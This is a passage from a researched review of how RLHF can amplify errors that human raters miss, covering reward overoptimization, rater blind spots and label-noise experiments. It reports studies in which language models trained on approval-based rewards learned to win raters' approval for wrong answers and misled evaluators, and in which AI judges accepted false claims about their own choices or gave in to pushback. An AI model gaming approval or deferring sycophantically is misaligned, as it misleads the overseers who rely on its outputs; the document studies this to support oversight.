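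They start from the same idealized result of RLHF that Lambert derives, with its weight of $e^{r/\beta}$ for each answer. (Shapira and colleagues use $\beta$ for the inverse of the penalty strength. The formulas here keep Lambert's meaning, so a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimization.) Let $g$ be 1 for an answer with the bad behavior and 0 for any other. For a single prompt, the share of bad answers changes by

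$$\text{new share} - \text{old share} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}\left(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

with the covariance and the average taken over the starting model's answers. The denominator is always positive, so the covariance determines the direction. Training makes the behavior more common exactly when bad answers have a higher average weight $e^{r/\beta}$ than the others.

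If bad answers start with share $p$, and the average weights are $m_1$ for bad answers and $m_0$ for the rest, the new share is

$$\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

To apply the example here, suppose the score is the log-odds of approval, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of approval and the chance of rejection. An answer that raters approve 95% of the time then scores 1.56 points higher than one they approve 80% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, the higher-scoring answer's weight is about 23 times as large, and the share of polished wrong answers rises from 1% to about 19%. With $\beta = 0.25$, it rises to about 84%. These figures are for the case where all the other answers are correct. If some are obviously wrong and score lower, the share of polished wrong answers rises further.

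When optimization is weak, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the condition simplifies. The change is then approximately

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\left(\bar r_{\text{bad}} - \bar r_{\text{other}}\right)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score of each group. This is the mean-gap condition: a little optimization makes the bad behavior more common if bad answers score higher on average. With $\beta = 10$ in the example, their share rises only from 1% to about 1.2%.

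Shapira and colleagues then trace the score gap to the raters. Only comparisons between a bad answer and a good one can create it, since comparing two bad answers gives no information about how the groups differ. If the Bradley-Terry model can fit the raters' preferences exactly, and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, the score gap equals the log-odds that raters prefer the bad answer, averaged over the good-bad pairs.

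Training may not make bad answers more common even if raters prefer them in most comparisons. Suppose that 90% of the polished wrong answers each beat a sound answer 60% of the time, but the other 10% are so clumsy that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose the wrong answer in 54% of all comparisons, but the heavy losses of the clumsy answers make the average log-odds slightly negative. Very weak optimization would therefore make the whole group rarer. Stronger optimization would discard the clumsy answers and make the others more common, and with $\beta = 0.5$ the group's share would double to 2%. So whether the group grows or shrinks can depend on how hard the developer optimizes.

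Real reward models do not fit preferences exactly, but Shapira and colleagues show that the result still holds if the error is small enough. If all the true and predicted probabilities for these pairs lie between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are off by five percentage points on average, an average log-odds above 0.56 guarantees a positive score gap. Raters would exceed that threshold if they chose the bad answer 64% of the time in every such pair. An imperfect reward model may therefore still pass on a moderate shared bias.

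Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for why raters might prefer agreement to correction. A rater may find the agreeing answer more supportive of the user, or may share the user's mistaken belief. If the second explanation matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They leave this conjecture untested.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe another way raters can come to share errors. They suggest that raters under prolonged strain may come to favor answers that immediately validate the user's feelings. If 20% of the labels come from raters in that state, and it makes them 15 points more likely to choose the validating answer, the overall preference for that answer rises by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%. The fitted score gap then increases by 0.12. With $\beta = 0.5$, training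 multiplies the odds of the validating answer over the other by 1.27.

Adding more raters from the same population does not remove those 3 points. If people who work under the same conditions make correlated judgments, each added rater contributes less information than an independent one would. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that with groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters provide as much information as about 48 independent ones. This loss of precision is separate from the 3-point shift, which biases the estimate and can occur even when raters are independent. All of these figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters and direct evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation.

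Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. It subtracts a fixed penalty from the score of every bad answer to a given prompt:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

They prove that this penalty gives the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF result among those that produce bad answers no more often than the starting model. In the example, $\lambda$ is 1.56 points, which cancels the advantage of polish and returns the share to 1%. The penalty stops training from amplifying the errors but doesn't remove those the starting model already made. A single penalty shared by all the relevant prompts would be easier to apply, but it would hold the behavior at its old level only on average.

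To apply any such penalty, the developer needs a detector that can identify bad answers during training. This seems feasible for sycophancy, because it is easier to detect that an answer agrees with the user than that the answer is wrong, although the developer still has to know which users' beliefs are false. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector will be noisy and that the model may learn to exploit its mistakes. For the magazine answers, the detector would have to find the omitted sentence, and a buyer who had such a detector could give it to the raters.

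### How predicted and true reward part

Researchers had already studied a neighboring problem, in which the reward model fails to predict the labels its own source would give. The standard early experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements the researchers needed, so they replaced people with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimized against a smaller model and tracked both its score and the gold score.

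Both scores rose at first. After some point, the small model's score kept rising while the gold score fell, which Gao and colleagues call overoptimization. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the old one. For best-of-n it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives about 3.2 for $n = 64$ and 4.5 for $n = 256$. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence, the gold score $R$ followed these curves, with constants $a$ and $b$ fitted separately for each method:

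$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and loses its entire gain by twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, then confirmed its predictions with a run up to $n = 60{,}000$.

More training data and larger reward models improved the results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters overoptimized by about the same amount. In the researchers' setup, the KL penalty worked like stopping training earlier and did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance, though they caution that this could depend on their settings.

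Part of the gap between the scores comes from noise. If a predicted score is true quality plus independent noise, choosing outputs with high predicted scores also favors those whose noise happened to raise their scores. When quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of the predicted gain is real. But if noise were the only cause, the true score would still rise whenever the predicted score did. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline in the true score mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data, and the reward model may continue to reward length long after it has stopped helping.

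Fresh labels reduce this second problem. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, adds $b\,d \log k$ to the final gold score.

A blind spot would not respond this way, because the same raters would approve 95% of the polished wrong answers in every round. Gao and colleagues identify labelers who choose options that "only *appear* to match their intent" as a separate source of overoptimization, and acknowledge that their experiment cannot capture it. The experiment uses a gold model in place of the raters, and that model's judgments are correct by definition. If the developer's gold standard had been the raters' real approval, a blind spot would have appeared as a rising curve.

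*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and decline for methods that train the policy directly on recorded choices, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when judgments by the AI model GPT-4 stood in for true quality. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

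Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked when a KL penalty is enough to stop a policy from exploiting errors in its score. They model the score as true quality plus an error. If extreme values of both are very rare (the distributions have light tails), the error is independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. If the error has heavy tails, so that huge values are less rare, a policy can earn an enormous average score from a few outputs with extreme errors, while barely departing from the starting model and gaining nothing in quality.

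Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails, which is reassuring about freakish outputs but less so about shared errors. They say the assumption that errors are independent of answer quality is probably false in practice. A blind spot violates it directly, because raters overrate the answers in it when those answers are wrong.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data, a relationship that Gao and colleagues had not described cleanly. With $M$ comparisons and a limit $K$ on the KL divergence, they find that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

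$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The amount of optimization that the data can support grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify raising $K$ by only about 2.3. A developer who optimizes beyond that limit risks overoptimization.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the formula fitted well. In some runs they added random noise that reversed about a third of the labels. The fit was slightly looser, but the gain still grew in the same way. This suggests that more data can compensate for a great deal of the random error that careless raters introduce. The result does not extend to errors that raters share, because every label still came from the gold model's own scores. The researchers list tests with human preferences as future work.

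### Where the argument can fail

The arithmetic is secure once its assumptions hold, but each of them could be false for a given model and group of raters. The most important is that polish earns more approval than honest quality. Suppose that 5% of the model's answers are sound and so clear that they score above the polished wrong ones. Best-of-n now returns a polished wrong answer only if it draws at least one of those and none of the clear, sound ones:

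| Answers drawn | Polished wrong answers score highest | Clear, sound answers score higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 16 | 15% | 7% |
| 64 | 47% | 2% |
| 256 | 92% | almost 0% |

In the right-hand column, moderate selection makes the problem worse, but strong selection nearly eliminates it. Shapira and colleagues prove that the same reversal can occur in RLHF training when a few good answers get very high scores.

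Whether polish or quality scores higher varies by prompt. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-n selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on prompts where correction scored higher.

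The mechanism can therefore favor either truth or error, and on these questions the scores favored the truth more often than not. The result concerns reward models and answers written on request, and it does not show how much of the preference for agreement came from raters. Still, it is hard to reconcile with a strong claim that optimization generally favors errors.

The argument also fails if the model rarely or never produces the errors that raters miss, because best-of-n can only return something the model already produces. If polished wrong answers made up one in a million outputs instead of one in a hundred, best-of-256 would return one about 0.03% of the time. Similarly, in the formula from Shapira and colleagues, a behavior with a starting share of zero stays at zero. If a model almost always gives the right answer, training has little error to amplify.

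How often a model produces such answers also has to be measured, and a low rate before training is only partly reassuring. In the idealized formula, a one-in-a-million answer needs a weight about a million times the average to reach half of all outputs. At $\beta = 0.5$ that takes a lead of about 7 points, far more than the 1.56 in the example. But real training proceeds in steps, each starting from the policy the last one produced, so an answer that was too rare to find at first may become easier to find as related answers gain probability.

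Weak optimization limits the damage even if raters favor polished wrong answers and the model can produce them. Best-of-4 would return a polished wrong answer about 4% of the time. The developer knows $n$ or the KL divergence and so can choose how strongly to optimize, but must find the safe amount by experiment. Gao and colleagues could find the point where quality began to fall because they had a gold score to watch. A developer who watches only rater approval would see no such point in the example, because approval would keep rising.

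## Experiments on what raters miss while passing the checks

Researchers can look for shared errors without training a policy. They give raters answers with known faults and compare the faults the raters catch with their scores on attention checks.

### What 97% on an attention check measures

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings in *Play Favorites* for another purpose, to test whether AI models that grade answers favor their own answers. The test needed an independent measure of each answer's quality. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and trained in-house raters at Amazon scored the 5,364 answers on six qualities, with three raters per answer.

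The researchers made their attention checks by attaching an answer to the wrong prompt, reversing the word order of every sentence in it, or deleting up to a third of its characters. Raters who repeatedly gave such items high marks were removed from the task, and other raters redid their work. In the final data, raters got over 97% of the checks right, partly because of those removals.

A more experienced team also rated 210 of the ordinary answers, three times each. The raters compared with these experts, and with one another, as follows:

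| Quality | Within the experts' range | Correlation with experts | All three raters agree | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 84% | 0.56 | 68% | 0.47 |
| Completeness | 87% | 0.47 | 67% | 0.47 |
| Logical correctness | 92% | 0.37 | 90% | 0.31 |
| Faithfulness | 92% | 0.21 | 83% | 0.15 |
| Logical robustness | 95% | 0.23 | 87% | 0.14 |
| Conciseness | 95% | 0.12 | 88% | 0.15 |
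| Average | 91% | 0.33 | 81% | 0.28 |

Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The 91% looks excellent, but the 0.33 describes the same raters on the same answers.

The scoring rule explains some of the difference. A rating counted as accurate if it fell between the lowest and highest of the three expert ratings. Because most of the answers were good, a rater could stay within the range and agree with colleagues by giving high marks to nearly everything. On conciseness, three raters who each gave the top mark to a random 96% of answers would all agree 88% of the time without reading any of them. The rule also tends to produce higher accuracy on qualities where raters followed the experts less closely. Raters were least "accurate" on helpfulness, where their scores followed the experts' most closely.

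The low correlations don't prove that the raters missed errors. When almost every answer deserves a high mark, the ratings have little variation in quality to track, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues give the lopsided scores as a reason to distrust alpha. The experts may also have had blind spots. But the 97% is evidence only that raters noticed scrambled or misplaced text, not that they graded coherent answers well.

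*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) has a smaller example from a project that labeled TikTok comments about immigrants. One candidate passed the attention checks but hardly agreed with the other candidates about which comments were negative (average kappa 0.13), and did not join the final six. The attention checks missed these odd judgments, but an agreement check caught them because they came from only one person.

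### Confident wording and missing steps

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) looked more directly at what attentive raters miss. The researchers hired native English speakers with perfect approval records on Prolific. As an attention check, they showed a model's answer to one prompt under a different prompt. Raters scored the misplaced answer below the one next to it more than 97% of the time.

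Raters also showed a halo effect when judging the misplaced answers. They marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first and let it influence their specific judgments. A separate group gave each answer one overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered that score the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the prompt lowered it much less.

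In their main experiment they varied the tone. A hidden instruction told the models to write cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if they knew it well. Crowdworkers then searched the answers for seven kinds of error, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers went through 300 of the answers themselves. These are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error:

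| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Smallest share of faulty answers that crowdworkers can have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two if every error that crowdworkers reported was real and the 300 answers are representative of the rest. The crowdworkers' ranking of the styles by number of errors was the reverse of the researchers'. Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most.

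The researchers' side of the comparison is weaker because they knew what they were testing, the tone was plain from the text, and each of their rates is based on at most about 60 answers. With so few answers, the gap between 12.5% and 24.6% could be partly luck, though the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much harder to attribute to chance.

Some of the crowdworkers' misses may be due to how the ratings were collected. Crowdworkers earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers, and the median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, a rater had to make fourteen error judgments, look up facts, and give two overall scores. The researchers also combined about four ratings per answer by taking the most common one. If each rater notices an error 30% of the time, the combined rating includes it only about 22% of the time. The table therefore shows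 what a normal rating process catches, and well-paid raters with an hour per answer might catch far more.

Better instructions seem to help a little. Raters who had worked through the list of errors gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely than the scores of raters who judged only overall quality.

Hosking and colleagues also found that answers that sounded more assertive received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. At the same quality score, Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B, which had a different kind of preference training. They call this comparison preliminary, and it is weak evidence about the effect of RLHF because the two companies' models differ in many other ways.

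A later experiment planted the errors, which removes the doubt about who was right. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 Mechanical Turk workers a picture of a social situation and an AI model's explanation of why the behavior in it was acceptable or not. The researchers started from explanations that they had checked for errors, and then removed a necessary step, added a contradiction, or invented a detail. Each worker saw just one explanation and reported whether it contained a factual or logical error:

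| Explanation | Workers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

Since 15.5% of workers reported an error where there was none, some of the 39.4% were probably right by accident. Omissions were also the most common fault in unaltered AI-written explanations, which supports using an omitted sentence in the magazine example. Detection rates stayed about the same when Park and colleagues excluded people who answered quickly, so a minimum answer time would not have removed the problem.

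They also varied the tone by substituting words such as "might" or "definitely". A confident tone cut the odds that a worker reported an error to about 0.61 times those for a neutral tone, which would lower a 50% detection rate to 38%. The effect is in the same direction as the earlier finding but much smaller. The estimate also pools sound and flawed explanations, so a confident tone may have made workers less likely to object to any explanation, whether or not it was flawed. Moral judgments about pictures also differ greatly from fact-checking, where a rater can look up the answer.

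Hedged wording can also help people catch an AI's mistakes. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted an AI partner's wrong statements 59% of the time when it made them plainly and 34% when it hedged them. Acceptance of correct statements hardly changed. But the experimenters had used the right answers to decide which statements to hedge. When the AI hedged according to its own uncertainty, it hedged 13 correct statements along with 29 wrong ones, and people became no better at telling correct statements from wrong ones than they were without hedges.

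People miss some errors that they can easily confirm once someone points them out. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examines DeFacto, a dataset in which people had marked where summaries departed from their source texts. An AI model proposed further errors, and human annotators accepted or rejected them. Of 500 summaries originally labeled consistent, 128 contained an inconsistency. Raters might catch most errors of this kind if they knew where to look.

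### Raters who defend a choice they did not make

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters would notice when they were shown an answer as their choice that they had not picked. The method comes from psychology research on choice blindness. In 2005 Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces they preferred, secretly handed them the other photograph, and asked for their reasons. People noticed about 13% of the swaps at the time.

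Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific, all with approval rates of at least 95%. Each compared 20 pairs of short AI answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset. After some choices, a new page showed one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the answer the person had rejected. The answer had no A or B label, and the participant could not see the two answers side by side.

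Participants objected on 18 of the 200 swapped trials, so 91% went undetected. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants never objected. One participant had chosen a tentative but reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, which mentioned the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

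That case is striking but not typical. Wu sorted the justifications by which answer they described:

| Justification | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Described the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% |

Participants clearly adopted the swapped answer in only 21% of the justifications. In more than a third, they gave reasons that fitted their original choice, perhaps because they wrote from memory and did not reread the page. Nine people who had never objected during the task described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards, so some participants may have noticed and kept quiet. AI models did the initial sorting of the justifications, and Wu acknowledges that more checking by people would strengthen it.

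The experiment tests whether people remember their choice, so the 91% figure is not an error rate for labels. In ordinary rating work, the system stores the answer the rater clicks, and nobody swaps it. A person could fail the test and still be excellent at finding mistakes. Participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, barely more than chance, so many may have had no strong preference between the answers and little reason to care which one appeared on the next page.

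The result weakens one possible safeguard, in which a buyer asks raters to explain their choices and treats a fluent, relevant explanation as proof of a considered judgment. In this experiment, people wrote such explanations for answers they had rejected, and neither length nor writing time distinguished these from explanations of answers they had actually chosen.

### The same manipulation on AI judges

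Buyers who distrust human raters can use AI models instead, and AI models do well on simple attention checks. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowdworkers passed a check designed to be easy and visible, despite screening, pilot rounds and a bonus for passing. Two AI models, Gemma3 and o3-mini, passed it but did worse on subtler errors. Careless work is evidently still common in some tasks, and passing the check is weak evidence that a person or an AI model judges well.

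Wu gave fifteen AI models 200 of the HH-RLHF pairs. Each model chose an answer from each pair and explained why. The experimenter then congratulated it on choosing the other answer and asked for more detail. Nine of the models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six did so in 4.1% to 33%.

Those models could still see their first reply, so they only had to check it. When Wu had the models give only a choice in the first reply, without reasons, four of the fifteen accepted the false attribution significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models almost never accepted it in either condition, so not all AI judges have this weakness.

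Open disagreement had a much larger effect. The experimenter stated the model's choice correctly, said that the other answer was much better, and suggested that the model reconsider. The median model gave in on 91.4% of trials. (That figure covers thirteen models, because a coding error spoiled this condition for two.)

A buyer who collects one verdict and never argues with the judge avoids both problems. The experiment matters more for judges that join a discussion or review their own earlier verdicts. It does not show how many wrong answers the models would have approved initially. The models tested, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are also not among the strongest available in late 2026.

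### Random flips

A dataset can contain many wrong labels and still train a good reward model. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed a random share of the labels in four public preference datasets. With 30% reversed, reward models kept 78.9% to 95.4% of their best accuracy, depending on the dataset and the model. Shen and colleagues conclude that performance is largely unaffected until 30% to 40% of the labels are wrong.

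If the best accuracy was 70%, keeping 78.9% of it, the lower end of that range, means 55%, when guessing gives 50%. Most of the results were above 90% of the best accuracy, though, and other work is consistent with this. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports 80.4% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, after training with 25% random labels, and 75.7% with 50%. Performance fell more on subtle comparisons and reasoning questions than on questions about safety.

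The reason is simple. If a share $p$ of raters prefers answer A and a random share $s$ of the labels is reversed, the data show A winning with probability

$$p' = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2s)\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

As long as $s$ is below one half, $p'$ stays on the same side of 50% as $p$. An answer that leads by two points wins 88% of comparisons. It still wins 80% after 10% of the labels are reversed and 65% after 30%, though its fitted lead shrinks to 1.4 points and then to 0.6. The predictions of Shen and colleagues' models likewise moved toward 50% and mostly did not reverse.

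Cai and Li use the same formula for an inattentive rater, with attentiveness $\eta = 1 - 2s$. Reversing 30% of the labels has the same effect as raters guessing on 60% of the items, since half of all guesses are right. The finding is therefore direct, reassuring evidence about careless workers. It agrees with the noisy-label runs by Aouad and colleagues, whose theory requires more comparisons when labels are noisy.

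### Flips on close calls

Wu repeated the exercise with two small reward models, which had 86 million and 2 billion parameters and were trained on 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF, and looked more closely at effects that accuracy doesn't measure. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. The smaller model's gap halved when 16% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at 33%.

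Wu also chose which labels to reverse. In one condition they belonged to the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps, and in another to the 30% with the smallest. The following table gives the share of test pairs on which the smaller model changed its preference compared with training on the original labels:

| Labels reversed | Preferences that changed |
|---|---|
| Random 10% | 11% |
| Random 30% | 20% |
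| Clearest 30% | 23% |
| Closest 30% | 40% |
| Random 50% | 44% |

At 50% the labels contain no information, so 30% wrong labels on close calls did nearly as much damage as complete noise. This matters because human raters are most likely to be wrong on close calls. The table also shows that with 10% of labels reversed, 11% of preferences changed, but accuracy barely moved because about as many preferences became right as became wrong. Some of these changes would probably occur between any two training runs.

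*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) seems to contradict this. It reports that reversing the labels on the 20% of pairs with the weakest preferences improved the reward model. The difference is that the earlier researchers believed many of those labels were mistakes and reversed them to correct the data, while Wu treated the original labels as right. Both results suggest that labels on close pairs have a large influence, but neither shows which labels are true.

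Wu then ran a best-of-n test. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model trained on altered labels selected the answer it scored highest. The reward model trained on unaltered labels then scored the selected answers. Selecting answers with the unaltered-label model gained 0.335 points. The gain shrank as the share of reversed labels grew, and at 50% it was zero.

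The damaged reward models gave higher top scores as $n$ rose every time, which Wu calls an illusion of optimization. The highest of 64 scores cannot be lower than the highest of the first 16, so this result is guaranteed and isn't a discovery about reward models.

Statistical tests could detect even the 10% corruption, but they required several training runs or a reward model known to be clean, and developers seldom have either. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, one of the datasets Shen and colleagues used. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half the examples, and people found the bug only by inspecting the data months after its release.

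These experiments still provide little evidence about raters' blind spots. Wu's program reversed the labels, and no policy had learned to write the answers that raters misjudged. Even the flips on close calls depended on how similar the two scores were, not on a feature such as polish that a policy could learn to produce.

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 comparisons pair a polished wrong answer with a correct one, and that raters choose the wrong one 80% of the time. That makes 160 wrong labels, or 1.6% of the data. If these were scattered at random, they would shrink every preference by about 3% and reverse none. Because they are concentrated in one type of comparison, they train the reward model to score the polished answer 1.4 points higher. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that ordinary training does not remove this kind of systematic error.

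The reward models in *Beyond Binary Preferences* were also robust to raters who scored too generously or too strictly. That robustness does not help with blind spots, because a blind spot changes the order of the answers, while adding a point to every answer does not.

The usual accuracy test would also miss the raters' mistake. In the experiments with random flips, researchers flipped training labels but kept the original test labels, so the damage could show up as lost accuracy. A developer normally gets both sets of labels from the same raters. On the 200 comparisons above, a reward model that had learned the raters' mistake would match about 80% of new labels from those raters, compared with about 20% for one that preferred the sound answers, so the developer would keep the first model.

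## Experiments with answers trained to win approval

In the experiments with reversed labels, a program made the mistakes and no policy learned to exploit them. Wen and colleagues instead trained language models on rewards that stood in for human approval, then paid people to judge answers from before and after the training. They presented the results in 2025 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference. A year later, ICLR published a critique by three researchers who had rerun part of the training. Accuracy rose sharply in their run, whereas the original study had found no improvement.

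### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Three to five people, working without a time limit, had determined the right answer to each question. Wen and colleagues kept that answer and the most popular wrong one. The model had to choose between the two and argue for its choice.

The programming task used problems from the APPS collection, which came with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem.

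Both starting models had about 7 billion parameters. The reading model, a version of Llama 2, had learned its format from 531 examples of answers with arguments, and the programming model had learned its format from 2,148 reference solutions. The researchers then trained them against three rewards using proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

Two of the rewards were for the reading task. The task-specific reward model was trained on 8,525 judgments of answers and arguments from an earlier study, whose judges were told to do their best and had no time limit. The general reward model was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors enter a prompt and vote for the better of two answers.

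No large enough collection of human judgments existed for programming, so the researchers watched how their raters worked in a pilot study. The raters wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests supplied with the problem, so a program that passed only those two received the same reward as a perfect one.

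The rule's correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one rater and another. The correlation between an answer's true correctness and the verdicts was lower, at 0.49.

### Raters with good reason to be careful

Wen and colleagues screened their evaluators with practice tasks, which served the same purpose as a gold-question test. For the reading task, they hired 45 native English speakers through the freelance marketplace Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and had each judge ten practice arguments. They dismissed people with very low accuracy, especially those who simply agreed with the model, and kept 35. For the programming task, they hired 20 people, mainly computer science and electronic engineering students, and gave each ten practice programs. They removed anyone who submitted what looked like ChatGPT's assessments or who wrote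 tests in the wrong input format, and kept ten.

Readers had three minutes per item, with the passage on the screen. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests, but the interface stopped them from copying the code into a chatbot. Nobody saw the same question twice or knew which version of the model had produced an answer.

Readers earned twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one. Programmers also stated their confidence, which affected their pay. A correct verdict paid $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75%, a wrong verdict paid $1 at full confidence and $2 at 75%, and "unsure" paid $2. The scheme rewarded correct verdicts, but programmers could expect to earn the most by always claiming full confidence, since even a coin flip would then earn $5 on average. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the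 confidence figures as probabilities.

### More approval for the same number of correct answers

The raters judged answers to 250 questions in each dataset. An answer counted as approved if the rater's confidence in it was above 50%. Correctness hardly changed, but approval rose with all three rewards:

| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
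| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approval rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

These figures also make it possible to work out where the extra approval went. Let $A$ be the share of answers that raters approve, $E$ the share they judge wrongly, and $C$ the share that are correct. The share of all answers that are both wrong and approved is then

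$$W = \frac{A + E - C}{2}$$

because $A$ and $E$ both count the approved wrong answers, and subtracting $C$ removes everything else. If correctness stayed exactly the same, $W$ rose by about 8 points with the general reward model and 14 points in programming, so nearly all the new approvals went to wrong answers. With the task-specific reward model $W$ rose by about 11 points although total approval rose by only 6, which means that raters also approved fewer of the correct answers than before.

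Carelessness is a poor explanation for this. The raters had passed a screening, and they earned more when they were right. The readers used the full three minutes on both versions of the model, so they weren't rushing, though the time limit could have hidden some difference in effort. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety.

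Someone who guesses between two answers is wrong half the time, but readers were wrong 58.5% of the time after the language model was trained with the task-specific reward model. With 250 questions, the margin over 50% is not very large, but it suggests that the model's arguments led people toward wrong answers.

The error rate rose for 71% of the readers who judged the task-specific model, 76% of those who judged the general one, and nine of the ten programmers, so the result was not due to a few gullible people either. The programming comparison has the weakest statistical support ($p = 0.049$), as expected with so few people. The false approval rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, about 100 in each setting. Increases of 18 to 24 points are still hard to attribute to chance in samples of that size.

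As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained a model in a similar way but rewarded it for true correctness. On a random 160 of the 250 questions, its correctness rose while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false approval rate increased much less than it had with the approval-based rewards, so reinforcement learning does not automatically make errors harder to see.

The control is easier to interpret for programming than for reading. The reading model was rewarded only for its choice of answer, so its arguments stayed unconvincing and many raters chose "unsure", which counted as disapproval. A low false approval rate can therefore mean either that raters spotted the errors or that the arguments didn't persuade them. In programming, raters became more confident and their confidence became more accurate.

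### Better evidence for the wrong answer

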